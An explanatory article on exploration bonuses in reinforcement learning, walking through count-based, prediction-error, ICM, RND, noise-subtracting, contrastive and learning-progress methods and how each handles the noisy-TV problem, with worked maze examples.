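# Rewarding Progress, Novelty and Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning Without Rewarding Noise

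## What an exploration bonus is, and two meanings of progress

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, which may be a video game, a simulated robot or a set of mathematics problems. It then picks an action and receives a reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

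The task reward, often called extrinsic reward, is the reward that defines the task, such as points for winning a game. An exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, is a second reward that designers add so that the agent tries more things than it would with the task reward alone. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines the bonus strictly, as one that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime and uses no hidden properties of the environment. Designers add such bonuses when training has one of two problems, both of which a small maze can illustrate.

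### A maze with two routes

The maze has one start, one exit and two corridors between them, one ten moves long and the other fourteen. On every square the agent can go north, south, east or west. On each corridor square, only one move leads on, and the other three drop the agent into a pit and end the attempt. The start square has two good moves, one into each corridor. The agent gets a task reward of 1 for reaching the exit and no reward for anything else. A rollout is one complete attempt, with all its observations, actions and rewards.

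The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of a rollout's rewards with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the short corridor gives a return of 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, because the reward arrives on the tenth move. The long corridor gives 0.95¹³, about 0.51.

An untrained agent that moves at random gets through the short corridor about once in a million rollouts (one in 4¹⁰), and through the long one about once in 268 million. Until it succeeds, every rollout has a return of zero, so training has no basis for preferring one action to another. This is called the sparse-reward problem. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ladosz, Weng and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a maze that grows until the agent never sees the reward. In the maze above, five more squares multiply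 the expected wait by 1,024. The most common form of exploration takes a random action some fraction of the time and shrinks that fraction as training goes on. In theory this finds the reward eventually, but Ladosz and colleagues note that it often takes impractically long. For years the standard example was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes how the agent gets a reward in this game only when it finds an object or leaves a room. Methods that reward novel states were the first to score in it.

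Suppose luck does bring the agent through the short corridor. Training makes those ten moves more likely, and before long the agent takes the short corridor in every rollout and never enters the other. The task reward doesn't penalize this. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* that when the agent can observe the full state of its environment, the usual objective always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in the same situation. Even if both corridors were ten moves long, alternating between them would earn no more than sticking to one. If luck had led the agent through the long corridor first, it might have settled there, at 0.51, without ever finding the better route.

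Whether learning a single route is a problem depends on what happens afterwards. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a forest with several paths, where an agent trained in the ordinary way may memorise the shortest path and then fail once it is closed. Similarly, if the short corridor in the maze is blocked, the agent is worse off than a beginner, because its policy now strongly favours moves that lead to a wall. Language models narrow in the same way. *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, that solved one calculus problem correctly in every recorded attempt, always by differentiating the function directly.

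### What the bonus adds

The usual way to bring in a bonus is to add it to the task reward at every step:

r = r_task + β·r_bonus

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses this form. The coefficient β sets how much task reward the agent should give up for one unit of bonus. When β = 0, the bonus has no effect. A designer can also drop the task reward and train on the bonus alone.

The maze shows what the exchange rate does. Let the agent have mastered the short corridor, and let a novelty bonus (a bonus for what the agent has seldom seen) pay 1 whenever it enters a square for the first time in all of training. The short corridor then pays no bonus, and its return stays at 0.63. A first walk down the long corridor crosses thirteen new squares before the exit, worth 9.73 after discounting, so its return is 0.51 + 9.73β. The two are equal at β ≈ 0.012. With a smaller β the agent does better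 to stay where it is, and with a larger one the detour pays. The bonus also arrives with the first new square, so training has something to work with long before the agent reaches the exit. (Practical novelty bonuses usually shrink over many visits instead of vanishing after one, which leaves training time to act on them.)

The figure 0.012 is specific to this maze. Doubling the bonus and halving β would leave the total reward unchanged. Setting β for a real task is a separate problem, because the right value depends on the sizes of both rewards and on how they change during training.

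### Three aims

Surveys tend to sort exploration bonuses by what they measure. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022), for instance, divides them into surprise, novelty and skill learning. A designer does better to start with the bonus's purpose. It may be meant to help the agent find any solution at all, to help it learn how its environment works (perhaps for later tasks), or to make the finished agent keep several solutions. A method that serves one of these aims can fail at another.

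The novelty bonus in the maze helps the agent find a solution by drawing it along the corridors. Once every square is familiar, the bonus runs out and only the task reward is left. Training then gradually returns the agent to the short corridor, and it stops taking the long one it had explored.

Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, propose a method that assigns the policy a label at the start of each rollout. It gives a diversity bonus, a reward for behaving differently from other policies or skills, when the visited states make the label easy to guess and the return is within a set margin of the best achievable return. They estimate that best return by first training an ordinary agent on the task. In the maze, the long corridor would qualify with a margin of 0.12 but not with 0.10. The method is of little help in finding the first solution to a maze, because there is no useful estimate of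 the best return until an agent has solved it.

Learning about the environment can differ from both. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works out mathematically which policies would earn the most bonus, without training any agents. Its main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode the display keeps answering button presses with digits and colours, following a partly random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in either mode.

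Inspecting yields strictly more information than playing. An agent that inspected could imitate the display's output from the known rule, whereas an agent that chose play can wait through any finite silence and still not know whether the alarm is yet to come. But a count-based novelty bonus favours play whenever the agent collects it over 64 steps or more, and two bonuses for surprising observations favour play at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. A bonus for information gained about the alarm favours inspection at those same discount factors. Rewarding diversity can also fail to favour the informative action. Viteri and colleagues show this for DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which rewards an agent for skills that are easy to tell apart. They construct a separate five-state environment in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact, and the policies that maximise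 the DIAYN objective take that action at most half the time.

These environments were designed to expose the failures, and the results describe ideal optima rather than training runs, so they don't show how often real agents go wrong. They do show that a better optimiser would not fix the problem in these environments, because the optimum itself is at fault. Belikov suggests combining objectives so that each compensates for another's failures, but the experiments to test this are still to come.

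### Learning progress and task progress

"Progress" has two meanings in this field, and a reward for progress may be based on either. Learning progress is how much the agent's predictions or success rate have recently improved. Task progress is how far the agent currently is through a task, whether or not it is learning anything.

On the agent's thousandth walk down the short corridor, its task progress rises from zero to complete in ten moves. Its learning progress is zero throughout, because it already predicted every square correctly and its success rate was already 100 per cent. Suppose there is also a side room next to the start, off both routes, with a door that the agent has not yet worked out how to open. While the agent experiments with the door, its predictions improve, so it makes learning progress but gets no nearer to the exit.

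So neither can replace the other as a reward. A bonus for task progress keeps rewarding the agent for following the mastered route and gives it no reason to explore the second corridor. A bonus for learning progress disappears on the mastered route, which is useful, but it also rewards the agent for learning about the door in the side room, even if the door has nothing to do with the task.

Learning progress and task progress also require different information. An agent can calculate learning progress from its own record alone, since this only involves comparing its recent performance with its earlier performance. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes a 2007 agent that sought out situations where it expected its squared prediction error to fall, and uses the name "competence progress" for the version based on performance at a task. Measuring task progress requires knowing where the task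 ends and what lies on the way. In a corridor, one can count squares, but in a building full of rooms, measuring the remaining distance correctly requires the shortest path to the goal. Finding that path amounts to solving the navigation problem, as Aubret and colleagues observed in 2019.

### Error that more data removes, and error that it does not

Rewarding learning progress is not simple, because many prediction errors are not a sign of something left to learn. Suppose that the door in the side room opens exactly when a switch beside it is up, and that a fair coin is tossed on a table nearby. The agent's model predicts the probability that the door will open and the probability that the coin will land heads. Its error on each is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

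A model with no information about either one predicts 0.5 each time, and its error is 0.25 on both the door and the coin. After some tries it learns the rule about the switch, and its error on the door falls to 0. Its error on the coin is still 0.25 after a million flips, because 0.5 was already the best possible forecast. Error that more data can remove, like the door's, is called reducible, and error that comes from randomness, like the coin's, is called irreducible. Hou and colleagues use the statistical terms, epistemic uncertainty for the first and aleatoric uncertainty for the second.

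Most things in an environment have both reducible and irreducible error. If the coin were bent and landed heads nine times in ten, a model that started at 0.5 could lower its average squared error from 0.25 only to 0.09, so 0.16 of the original error was reducible. How much is reducible also depends on what the agent can observe. If the switch were hidden behind a wall and someone flipped it at random, the agent could predict the door no better than a coin toss.

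On the first visit the two errors are the same size, so size alone is a poor guide to what the agent can still learn. A bonus equal to the prediction error rewards the agent for the door until it has learned to predict it, but rewards it for the coin forever, a trap researchers call the noisy TV. If rollouts have no time limit, endless flipping at γ = 0.95 is worth 5β, which is more than walking to the exit is worth for any β above about 0.13. Rewarding the fall in error avoids this in principle, because the coin's error does not fall. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) takes a related approach, subtracting an estimate of the irreducible error from the current error, which leaves a positive reward for what the agent can still learn and close to nothing for the coin. But that estimate also has to come from data. Hou and colleagues call separating the two kinds of error extremely challenging, and say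 that most methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of experience before they can filter out the noise.

### The designer's decisions

The decisions build on one another. A designer can start by asking whether a plain bonus for surprise or novelty is enough, and in an environment with little noise it may be. Otherwise, the bonus can reward improvement in the agent's model or, if there are many tasks to practise, changes in the success rate on each. If someone can judge how far along the task a situation is, the designer can also reward task progress. A designer who wants several solutions has to decide first what makes two behaviours different, then how to train for that difference without losing the task. The next step is to choose the value of β and the checks that reveal an agent pursuing its bonus instead of the task. Training a language model involves the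 same decisions, but they are harder because the rollout is often a written answer, and two answers can differ in nearly every word and still use the same method.

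## Why bonuses for surprise and novelty reward noise

The simplest exploration bonuses compare an agent's current observations with its past ones, either by counting visits or by checking a model's predictions. They can work very well in environments with little randomness. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained agents to find a vest in a nine-room map of the video game *Doom*, starting 270 steps away. Agents given a bonus for prediction error as well as the task reward scored 100 per cent, compared with 0 per cent for agents given the task reward alone. But if the environment contains something random, the same kind of bonus can keep the agent in front of it. The bonus formula determines which kinds of randomness have this effect.

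### Visit counts

A count-based bonus shrinks as n(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s, goes up. A common version is

r_bonus = 1/√n(s)

and Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, mention 1/n(s) as another. A low count is the only thing that earns this bonus. The first visit to a corridor square pays 1, the fourth pays 0.5 and the hundredth pays 0.1.

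Suppose a television in the maze's side room shows a new random picture at every step. If the screen is part of the observation, every step in front of it produces a state with a count of 1, so the agent receives the full bonus. That is ten times the bonus for the hundredth visit to the corridor square, and the gap keeps growing. Over 10,000 visits, the agent receives a total bonus of about 199 from the square and 10,000 from the television.

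Even a black-and-white television screen of ten by ten pixels can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, so random ones practically never repeat. A coin has only two faces, so after 200 tosses each has a count of about 100 and earns a bonus of about 0.1. Counts are therefore vulnerable to noise with very many outcomes, rather than to randomness in general. Consistent with this, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) remarks that agents with count bonuses had reliably avoided noisy TVs in small grid worlds.

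Outside small grid worlds, an agent sees most states at most once, so a plain count is useless even without a noisy television. Pseudo-counts address this by fitting a model of how common each kind of observation is, so that a new state similar to familiar ones gets a count above zero. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and Kim, 2024) notes that such methods break down when there are more novel states than the approximation can handle. Counting something coarser, such as stages of the task, avoids the problem, but someone has to choose what to count.

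### Prediction error

The other basic approach trains a model to predict the next observation s′ from the current observation and the action. The bonus is the squared difference between the prediction ŝ′ and what happens:

r_bonus = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

The agent earns it for any transition that its model currently predicts badly. Why the prediction is bad makes no difference.

On the fair coin, a model that predicts q has an average squared error of

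½(1 − q)² + ½q² = ¼ + (q − ½)²

Training can remove only the second term, so the agent keeps earning a bonus of 0.25 for each coin toss. Suppose the door's error starts at 0.25 and halves with each try. The door's bonuses over the whole of training then add up to 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5, which the agent can earn from two coin tosses.

Some versions of the bonus use the surprisal, −log p(s′), where p(s′) is the probability the model assigned to the next state. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that, once the model is perfect, the average bonus equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of how unpredictable it is, so the agent seeks out the transitions with the most entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 (in natural-log units), and a television with thirty equally likely channels has 3.40. An agent that has learned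 everything about the maze will therefore prefer the television to the coin, and the coin to any corridor.

### Features that predict the agent's own action

Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. A model that predicts pixels will never get the leaves right, and the agent has no use for them anyway. Their remedy, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), makes its predictions about a reduced description of each observation, and it has three parts:

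- An encoder φ turns each observation into a list of numbers, called features.
- An inverse model receives the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. Its mistakes train the encoder.
- A forward model receives the current features and the action and predicts the next features.

The bonus is the forward model's error, with a scaling factor η:

r_bonus = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

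The agent earns the bonus when it takes an action whose effect on these features the forward model can't yet predict. The leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so they don't help predict its action, and training does not push the encoder to represent them.

To test this, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the agent's view in the *Doom* task with white noise, which was always present and unaffected by the agent's actions. Such noise adds roughly the same error wherever the agent stands, so it doesn't draw the agent to any particular place, but it can hide the differences in error that should guide exploration. The ICM agent still got a perfect score. An agent with the same kind of bonus computed on raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the task without the noise.

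Features trained with an inverse model don't filter out noise that the agent can trigger. Suppose that one of the agent's actions switches a television to a random channel, and that the picture otherwise stays the same. Comparing two successive pictures then shows whether the agent took that action. Because the encoder processes each observation separately, the inverse model can detect a change of channel only if different channels have different features. Training therefore makes the features encode information about the picture. The forward model receives the action as input but can't predict which channel will come up, so its error stays high however long it trains.

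Burda and colleagues tested this television in their large-scale study, using a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 only at the goal. With the task reward alone, it never found the goal in any trial. With a prediction-error bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. When they added the television and an action that changed its channel, learning slowed drastically, both with action-predicting features and with features from a fixed random network.

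However, when the experiment ran for long enough, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently. One plausible reason is that the television mainly distracts agents while they are still searching for the goal. Once an agent has reached it a few times, the task reward can outweigh the bonus, provided β is small enough. The experiment is therefore good evidence that noise the agent can trigger slows learning, but weaker evidence that it prevents learning permanently.

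Action-predicting features have another drawback. An encoder trained to recognise the agent's actions may discard important things that the agent can't immediately affect, such as a vehicle coming towards it. The extra training also gave only a small advantage over random features. Across 48 Atari games without any task reward, agents with action-predicting features outscored a random agent in 75 per cent of games, compared with 70 per cent for agents with random features.

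### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), from the other 2018 paper, doesn't try to predict what happens next. It uses two neural networks. The target network f starts with random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is its error:

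r_bonus = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

An observation earns the bonus when it is unlike those the predictor has trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and the error on unseen images of the other digit fell as its share of the training set grew.

The target always gives the same output for a given observation, so the predictor can learn it. With a coin toss, the predictor only has to reproduce the target's output for a picture of heads and a picture of tails, not predict how the coin will land. After enough tosses, its error on both pictures is close to zero.

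Burda and colleagues compared RND with a bonus based on predicting the next observation, changing only the prediction problem. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent that predicted the next observation ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game was running with "sticky actions", a setting that randomly repeats the agent's previous action, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't know whether one more step would take it across. The experiment had unintentionally made the doorway a source of unpredictable observations, like a television showing random images.

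That agent finished with an average score of 400. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and no bonus did considerably better, at 2,497, and RND reached 8,152. The results varied a lot by game. On *Venture*, the two bonuses finished close together, at 1,712 and 1,859, while PPO alone scored 0.

RND protects against random moves between familiar observations, but not against observations that are new. For the television with endless random pictures, it behaves much like a count-based bonus. The predictor's error falls only as far as training on old pictures helps with new ones. RND can also reward states that are rare for reasons other than randomness. After collecting the task rewards they knew how to get, the agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that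 such dangerous states remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two practical difficulties: the random network needs proper initialisation, and the bonus disappears over time as the predictor adapts. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's outputs from a normal distribution and computing the bonus from statistics of those draws. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which is doubtful when one network produces them all and similar states get similar distributions.

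### Novelty within a rollout

A novelty bonus can also reset at the start of each rollout. In the simplest version, the agent receives 1 for an observation that hasn't yet occurred in the current rollout and 0 otherwise. Visiting all nine squares of the short corridor then gives a total of 9, before discounting, on the thousandth rollout as well as the first. This keeps the agent exploring after a bonus based on lifetime counts would have faded, which is useful when each rollout takes place in a different maze.

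It doesn't help with the television. A hundred steps in front of the screen earn a bonus of 100 in every rollout. A picture that never repeats is new both within a rollout and across training, so combining the two kinds of novelty, as the methods Never Give Up and NovelD do, doesn't remove the problem by itself. The coin is harmless because it can add at most 2 per rollout.

| Bonus | What earns it | A coin the agent can toss | A screen that never repeats |
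|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | A state with few earlier visits | Fades | Pays in full every time |
| Prediction error | A transition the model predicts badly | Pays 0.25 per toss forever | Keeps paying |
| ICM | A badly predicted change in action-related features | Keeps paying | Keeps paying if the agent's actions change the picture |
| RND | An observation unlike the predictor's training data | Fades | Pays as long as new pictures look unfamiliar to the predictor |
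| Novelty within a rollout | A first occurrence in this rollout | At most 2 per rollout | Pays in full every time |

### When learnable things look random

The noisy-TV problem can arise even in a fully predictable environment. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues warn that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the environment can cause it.

If a lamp in the maze flashes on every fourth step, a model that sees only the current frame can correctly predict darkness after a flash. After a dark frame, it can't tell whether the lamp has been dark for one, two or three steps, so its best prediction is a flash with probability 1/3. Its average squared error after dark frames is 2/9, and over the whole cycle it is 1/6. More data won't lower this error, but a model that sees the last three frames reduces it to zero.

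An agent may stare at something that isn't random, in which case a model with more memory or capacity may be the right fix. Any method that estimates irreducible error can also misclassify something learnable as random.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

If the trouble is that part of the error never goes away, one option is to estimate that part and take it off. Mavor-Parker and colleagues do this with what they call aleatoric mapping agents (AMA). Their network predicts the next observation and also the variance σ̂² that it expects around its prediction. For an observation with D components, the bonus is

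r_bonus = (1/D)·Σⱼ [(s′ⱼ − ŝ′ⱼ)² − η·σ̂ⱼ²]

where η sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract. What earns it is error beyond what the network expected.

The network learns to predict the variance by minimising its training loss. For one component with average squared error e and predicted variance v, the loss is e/(2v) + (λ/2)·log v. The first term penalises predicting a low variance when the error is large, and the second penalises predicting a high variance everywhere. The loss is lowest at v = e/λ, so with λ = 1 the predicted variance equals the average squared error. For the fair coin both are 0.25, and with η = 1 the bonus is zero. For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the bonus is −0.08 for heads and +0.72 for tails, which also averages to zero.

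The same formula has a weakness, because the variance output is fitted to all error, including error that more training would remove. While the model still predicts 0.5 for the door in the side room, its error there is 0.25. If the variance output reaches 0.25 before the model has learned what the switch does, the door earns no bonus either, and the agent loses its incentive to keep experimenting with it. AMA therefore depends on the model learning to predict a new situation before the variance output rises to match its error there.

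AMA still worked in the tests despite this. In the first test, which had no agent, a network saw a handwritten 0 or 1 and had to predict a second image, which was an exact copy after a 0 and a random digit from 2 to 9 after a 1. An ordinary prediction-error bonus stayed much larger for the random pairs, while AMA's bonus became equal for both kinds of pair. In the second test, agents explored small grid worlds of four or six rooms. Without a television, AMA and ordinary prediction error explored about equally well, and both beat an agent with no bonus. With a television that the agent's own actions could trigger, only AMA explored much of the environment. The result is encouraging because this kind of noise makes ICM fail, although the observations were simple coded grids and not camera images. *Curiosity-Critic* also subtracts an estimate of the noise, but it belongs with the methods that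 reward learning.

Oh and colleagues change the prediction problem. Their method, TeCLE, compresses the features of the next observation into a random code, reconstructs them from the code and the agent's action, and rewards the agent for the reconstruction error. They report that it is robust to noisy TVs in grid worlds and in Atari games with added randomness. TeCLE has an extra setting, the correlation between successive random draws in the code. They expected negative correlation to suit environments with a noisy TV and positive correlation to suit sparse rewards, and found that the best value did vary by environment. So the designer needs some idea of how noisy the environment is before training starts.

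### Disagreement among several models

Another repair trains several models on the agent's experience, each from a different random start, and uses the variance of their predictions as the bonus, so the agent earns it where the models disagree. If five models put the probability that the unfamiliar door will open at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the bonus is 0.04. As the models learn the rule about the switch, their predictions converge and the bonus goes to zero. It also goes to zero on the coin, because the models all come to predict 0.5, even though each still has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss.

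The models need data before they agree. If each model trains on its own sample of n tosses, its estimate of the coin has a variance of 0.25/n, so the bonus is around 0.01 after 25 tosses and 0.0001 after 2,500. The bonus shrinks quickly for a coin but can shrink slowly for a television, where the models have to agree on the average value of every pixel.

Rewarding disagreement between models requires training and running several of them instead of one, which was part of Mavor-Parker and colleagues' case for a single network. It also assumes that the models' mistakes differ. Models with the same architecture and the same data may generalise to a new room in the same wrong way, and the agent then gets no bonus for visiting the room, even though all the models predict it wrongly.

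### Learning which states follow which

The most recent fixes train a contrastive model to judge whether two states are related in time, instead of training a model to predict the next observation. The contrastive model learns features that distinguish real pairs, in which the second state came later in the same rollout as the first, from false pairs, which are matched at random. If a television shows a new random picture at every step, the picture doesn't help the model tell real pairs from false ones, so the features need not include it.

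In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a method of this kind, single-goal contrastive RL (SGCRL). It has no separate bonus. The designer specifies one goal state, and the policy takes the actions whose features best match the goal's. At first, the features of nearly all states resemble the goal's. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, training makes their features less similar to the goal's, so the agent moves on to states it hasn't ruled out.

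They compared SGCRL with PPO plus RND in a four-room maze of 11 by 11 units, with the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. For the noisy version, they added a third coordinate to the observation, which took a random value between 0 and 11 at every step in the bottom-left room and was always zero elsewhere. The agent couldn't influence the noise but could choose to stay in that room. They divided the space into cells, 121 without the noise and 371 with it, and measured the share that each method had visited after 300,000 steps.

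| | SGCRL | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|
| Cells visited, no noise | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Cells visited, noisy room | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Success rate, no noise | 98% | 90% |
| Fall in success rate with noise | about 8% | about 11% |

In the noisy maze, high coverage is a bad sign. A share of 0.91 is about 338 cells, and at least 217 of them existed only because of the random coordinate. PPO with RND also spent roughly two to four times as much of each rollout in the noisy room as SGCRL did, even after it had found the goal. Yet success fell by about the same amount for both methods. The noise wasted a lot of RND's exploration but didn't reduce its success much, perhaps because the maze was small enough for the waste to matter little.

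A second experiment replaced the noise with a third direction in which the agent could move freely but never needed to. PPO with RND visited 65 per cent of 1,331 cells, while SGCRL visited 40 per cent. A novelty bonus therefore also rewards harmless variation that is perfectly predictable. SGCRL's advantage in both experiments depends on someone being able to specify the goal state in advance. Bastankhah and colleagues studied only goal-reaching tasks, and they have no guarantee of how much experience the method needs.

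C-TeC, from Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, needs no goal. It uses one set of features φ for the current state and action and another, ψ, for a state s_f that came later in the same rollout, and pays for the distance between them:

r_bonus = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖

The agent receives this bonus in situations where the later states are hard to predict or far ahead in time. An earlier method, ETD, instead keeps the past states of the current rollout in memory and rewards the agent according to the estimated number of steps between the present state and the nearest of them. This estimate requires a specially structured network. In comparisons without added noise, a simulated ant covered its maze about equally well with either method. C-TeC did better with a humanoid robot and in the survival game *Crafter*, and ETD did better with a robot arm.

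To test C-TeC on noise, Mohamed and colleagues put a region of randomly coloured cells, which acts as a noisy television, in a 256 by 256 grid world. C-TeC covered every state, but they compared it only with the maximum possible coverage, so the test does not show whether the noise would have trapped other methods. Their argument for why C-TeC escapes also applies to noise that the environment redraws at each step. A television that keeps its picture until the agent presses a button is a harder case, because the current picture helps to identify later observations and encoding it in the features is therefore useful.

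C-TeC's bonus also doesn't fade to zero as the agent covers the environment. Mohamed and colleagues consider this an advantage over RND and ICM, and for pure exploration it probably is. But they trained without any task reward and leave combining the two to future work. A designer who adds the bonus to a task reward has to find another way to reduce it once the agent should focus on the task.

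## Rewarding what the agent's model learns

One of the oldest ways to address the noisy-TV problem is to reward the agent when its model's prediction error falls, instead of rewarding the error itself. The difficulty is measuring that fall correctly.

### From error to its decrease

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both kinds of bonus around 1991. In the first version, the agent earns its model's error on the transition it has just seen. In the second, the model takes one training step on that transition and the agent earns the improvement. *Curiosity-Critic* writes this as

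r_bonus = e_before − e_after

where the two terms are the errors on that transition before and after the step. If the error on the side-room door starts at 0.25 and halves with each try, the second version pays 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.25 for the door over the whole of training, half as much as the first. On the coin, it is supposed to pay nothing.

The system in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) was more elaborate than this formula. It had four networks, and the agent learned to seek situations in which it expected the estimated reliability of its predictions to rise. The reward therefore came from a learned estimate of reliability rather than from two errors on a single sample. In an artificial environment with randomness, the system could do better than earlier ones that ignored reliability and gathered data by methods such as random search.

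Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of data compression. A model that gives an outcome probability p can store that outcome in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions mean a shorter record. Compression progress is the number of bits that an improvement in the model saves on everything the agent has seen so far:

r_bonus = L_history(θ_old) − L_history(θ_new)

Here θ_old and θ_new are the model before and after the improvement, and L_history is the length of the record in bits. Twenty tries at the door take 20 bits when the model predicts 0.5 each time and almost none once it has learned the rule, so the reward for learning the rule is about 20. Twenty tosses of a fair coin take 20 bits both before and after training, so the reward is zero. For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the best possible model needs 0.47 bits per toss, and finding it saves 53 bits on a record of 100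 tosses.

An advantage of rescoring the whole history is that the bonus goes down if the model gets worse at something it once did well. But rescoring takes a lot of computation. Over 10,000 steps, the agent would have to rescore about 50 million stored transitions with each version of the model. Most later methods look for a comparison that takes less computation.

### Comparing errors from the same kind of situation

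One method that takes little compute is to compare recent errors with slightly older ones. Done carelessly, this rewards the agent for walking around. If the agent tosses the coin for ten steps and then walks down the mastered corridor for ten, its average error drops from 0.25 to 0 only because it has changed places.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, dealt with this by dividing the agent's situations into regions, each with its own predictor and its own record of errors. The agent starts with one region. When a region has collected enough examples, the method splits it in two, choosing the split so that outcomes within each part are as alike as possible. Most of the time the agent picks the action whose region shows the most progress:

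progress = average error in an older window − average error in the latest window

With the coin and the corridor in separate regions, moving between them no longer counts as progress.

The length of the windows matters a great deal. Even a perfect model of the bent coin has a squared error of 0.01 on heads and 0.81 on tails. The averages of two separate windows of ten tosses typically differ by about 0.11 through luck alone. With windows of 1,000 tosses the difference shrinks to about 0.01, but the agent needs 2,000 tosses to fill them. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, tried twelve window settings for a version of this signal on a simple prediction problem, and only one of them produced sensible behaviour. (Their version takes the absolute value of the difference, so a rising error also earns reward.)

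### A gain with nothing learned

A worse problem than luck is that the one-step formula rewards the agent even when its model has learned nothing. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a fair coin, which is already the best forecast. The coin lands heads, which counts as 1, and a training step moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55. The squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the agent receives a reward of 0.0475. If the coin had landed tails, the prediction would have moved to 0.45 and the reward would have been the same.

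In fact the model has become slightly worse. On a new toss, a prediction of 0.55 has an average squared error of 0.2525. The apparent progress comes from testing the model on the same sample it has just trained on.

A little algebra shows how bad this is. If each step closes a fraction α of the gap between prediction and outcome, the error after the step is (1 − α)² times the error before it. The one-step bonus is then

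r_bonus = [1 − (1 − α)²] · e_before

which for α = 0.1 is 0.19 times the raw error. For this simple learner, the second of the 1991 formulas is just the first one multiplied by a constant, and it attracts the agent to noise in exactly the same way. The trap does weaken if the learner takes smaller steps as it gathers data. With α = 1/n on the nth toss, the bonus shrinks towards zero.

Testing both versions of the model on a fresh toss removes the bias. If the new toss is heads, moving from 0.5 to 0.55 gives a bonus of 0.25 − 0.2025 = 0.0475. If it is tails, the bonus is 0.25 − 0.3025 = −0.0525. The average is −0.0025, which is the true change. Each individual bonus is still about twenty times as large in magnitude as that average, so the bonus remains noisy.

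The agent can make the comparison more precise by using an earlier model's average error over many tosses as the baseline for the current error on a fresh toss. But each error in that average must also be measured before the model trains on that toss. If the designer averages errors measured after the training step, the baseline settles at 0.2025 instead of 0.25, and the comparison shows a false loss of 0.0475. A bonus that subtracts this baseline from the current error shows a false gain instead.

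Designers sometimes also set negative bonuses to zero. On the fresh tosses above, the bonuses then become 0.0475 and 0, so the agent receives an average of 0.024 per toss even though its model is getting worse.

### γ-Progress: an old model against a new one

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, keep two copies of the model and reward the agent when the new one predicts better than the old one:

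r_bonus = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new)

L is the prediction loss on data that the agent has just collected. The method computes the bonus before it trains on that data, so it avoids the same-sample trap. After each training step, the old copy moves a little way towards the new one:

θ_old ← γ·θ_old + (1 − γ)·θ_new

Kim and colleagues set γ = 0.9995 in all their experiments, which makes the old copy a running average over roughly the last 2,000 updates. An earlier approach, δ-Progress, compared the current model with the one from δ updates ago, which meant storing every model in between. They found it impractical to store more than three. Their running average needs only one extra copy, however many updates it covers.

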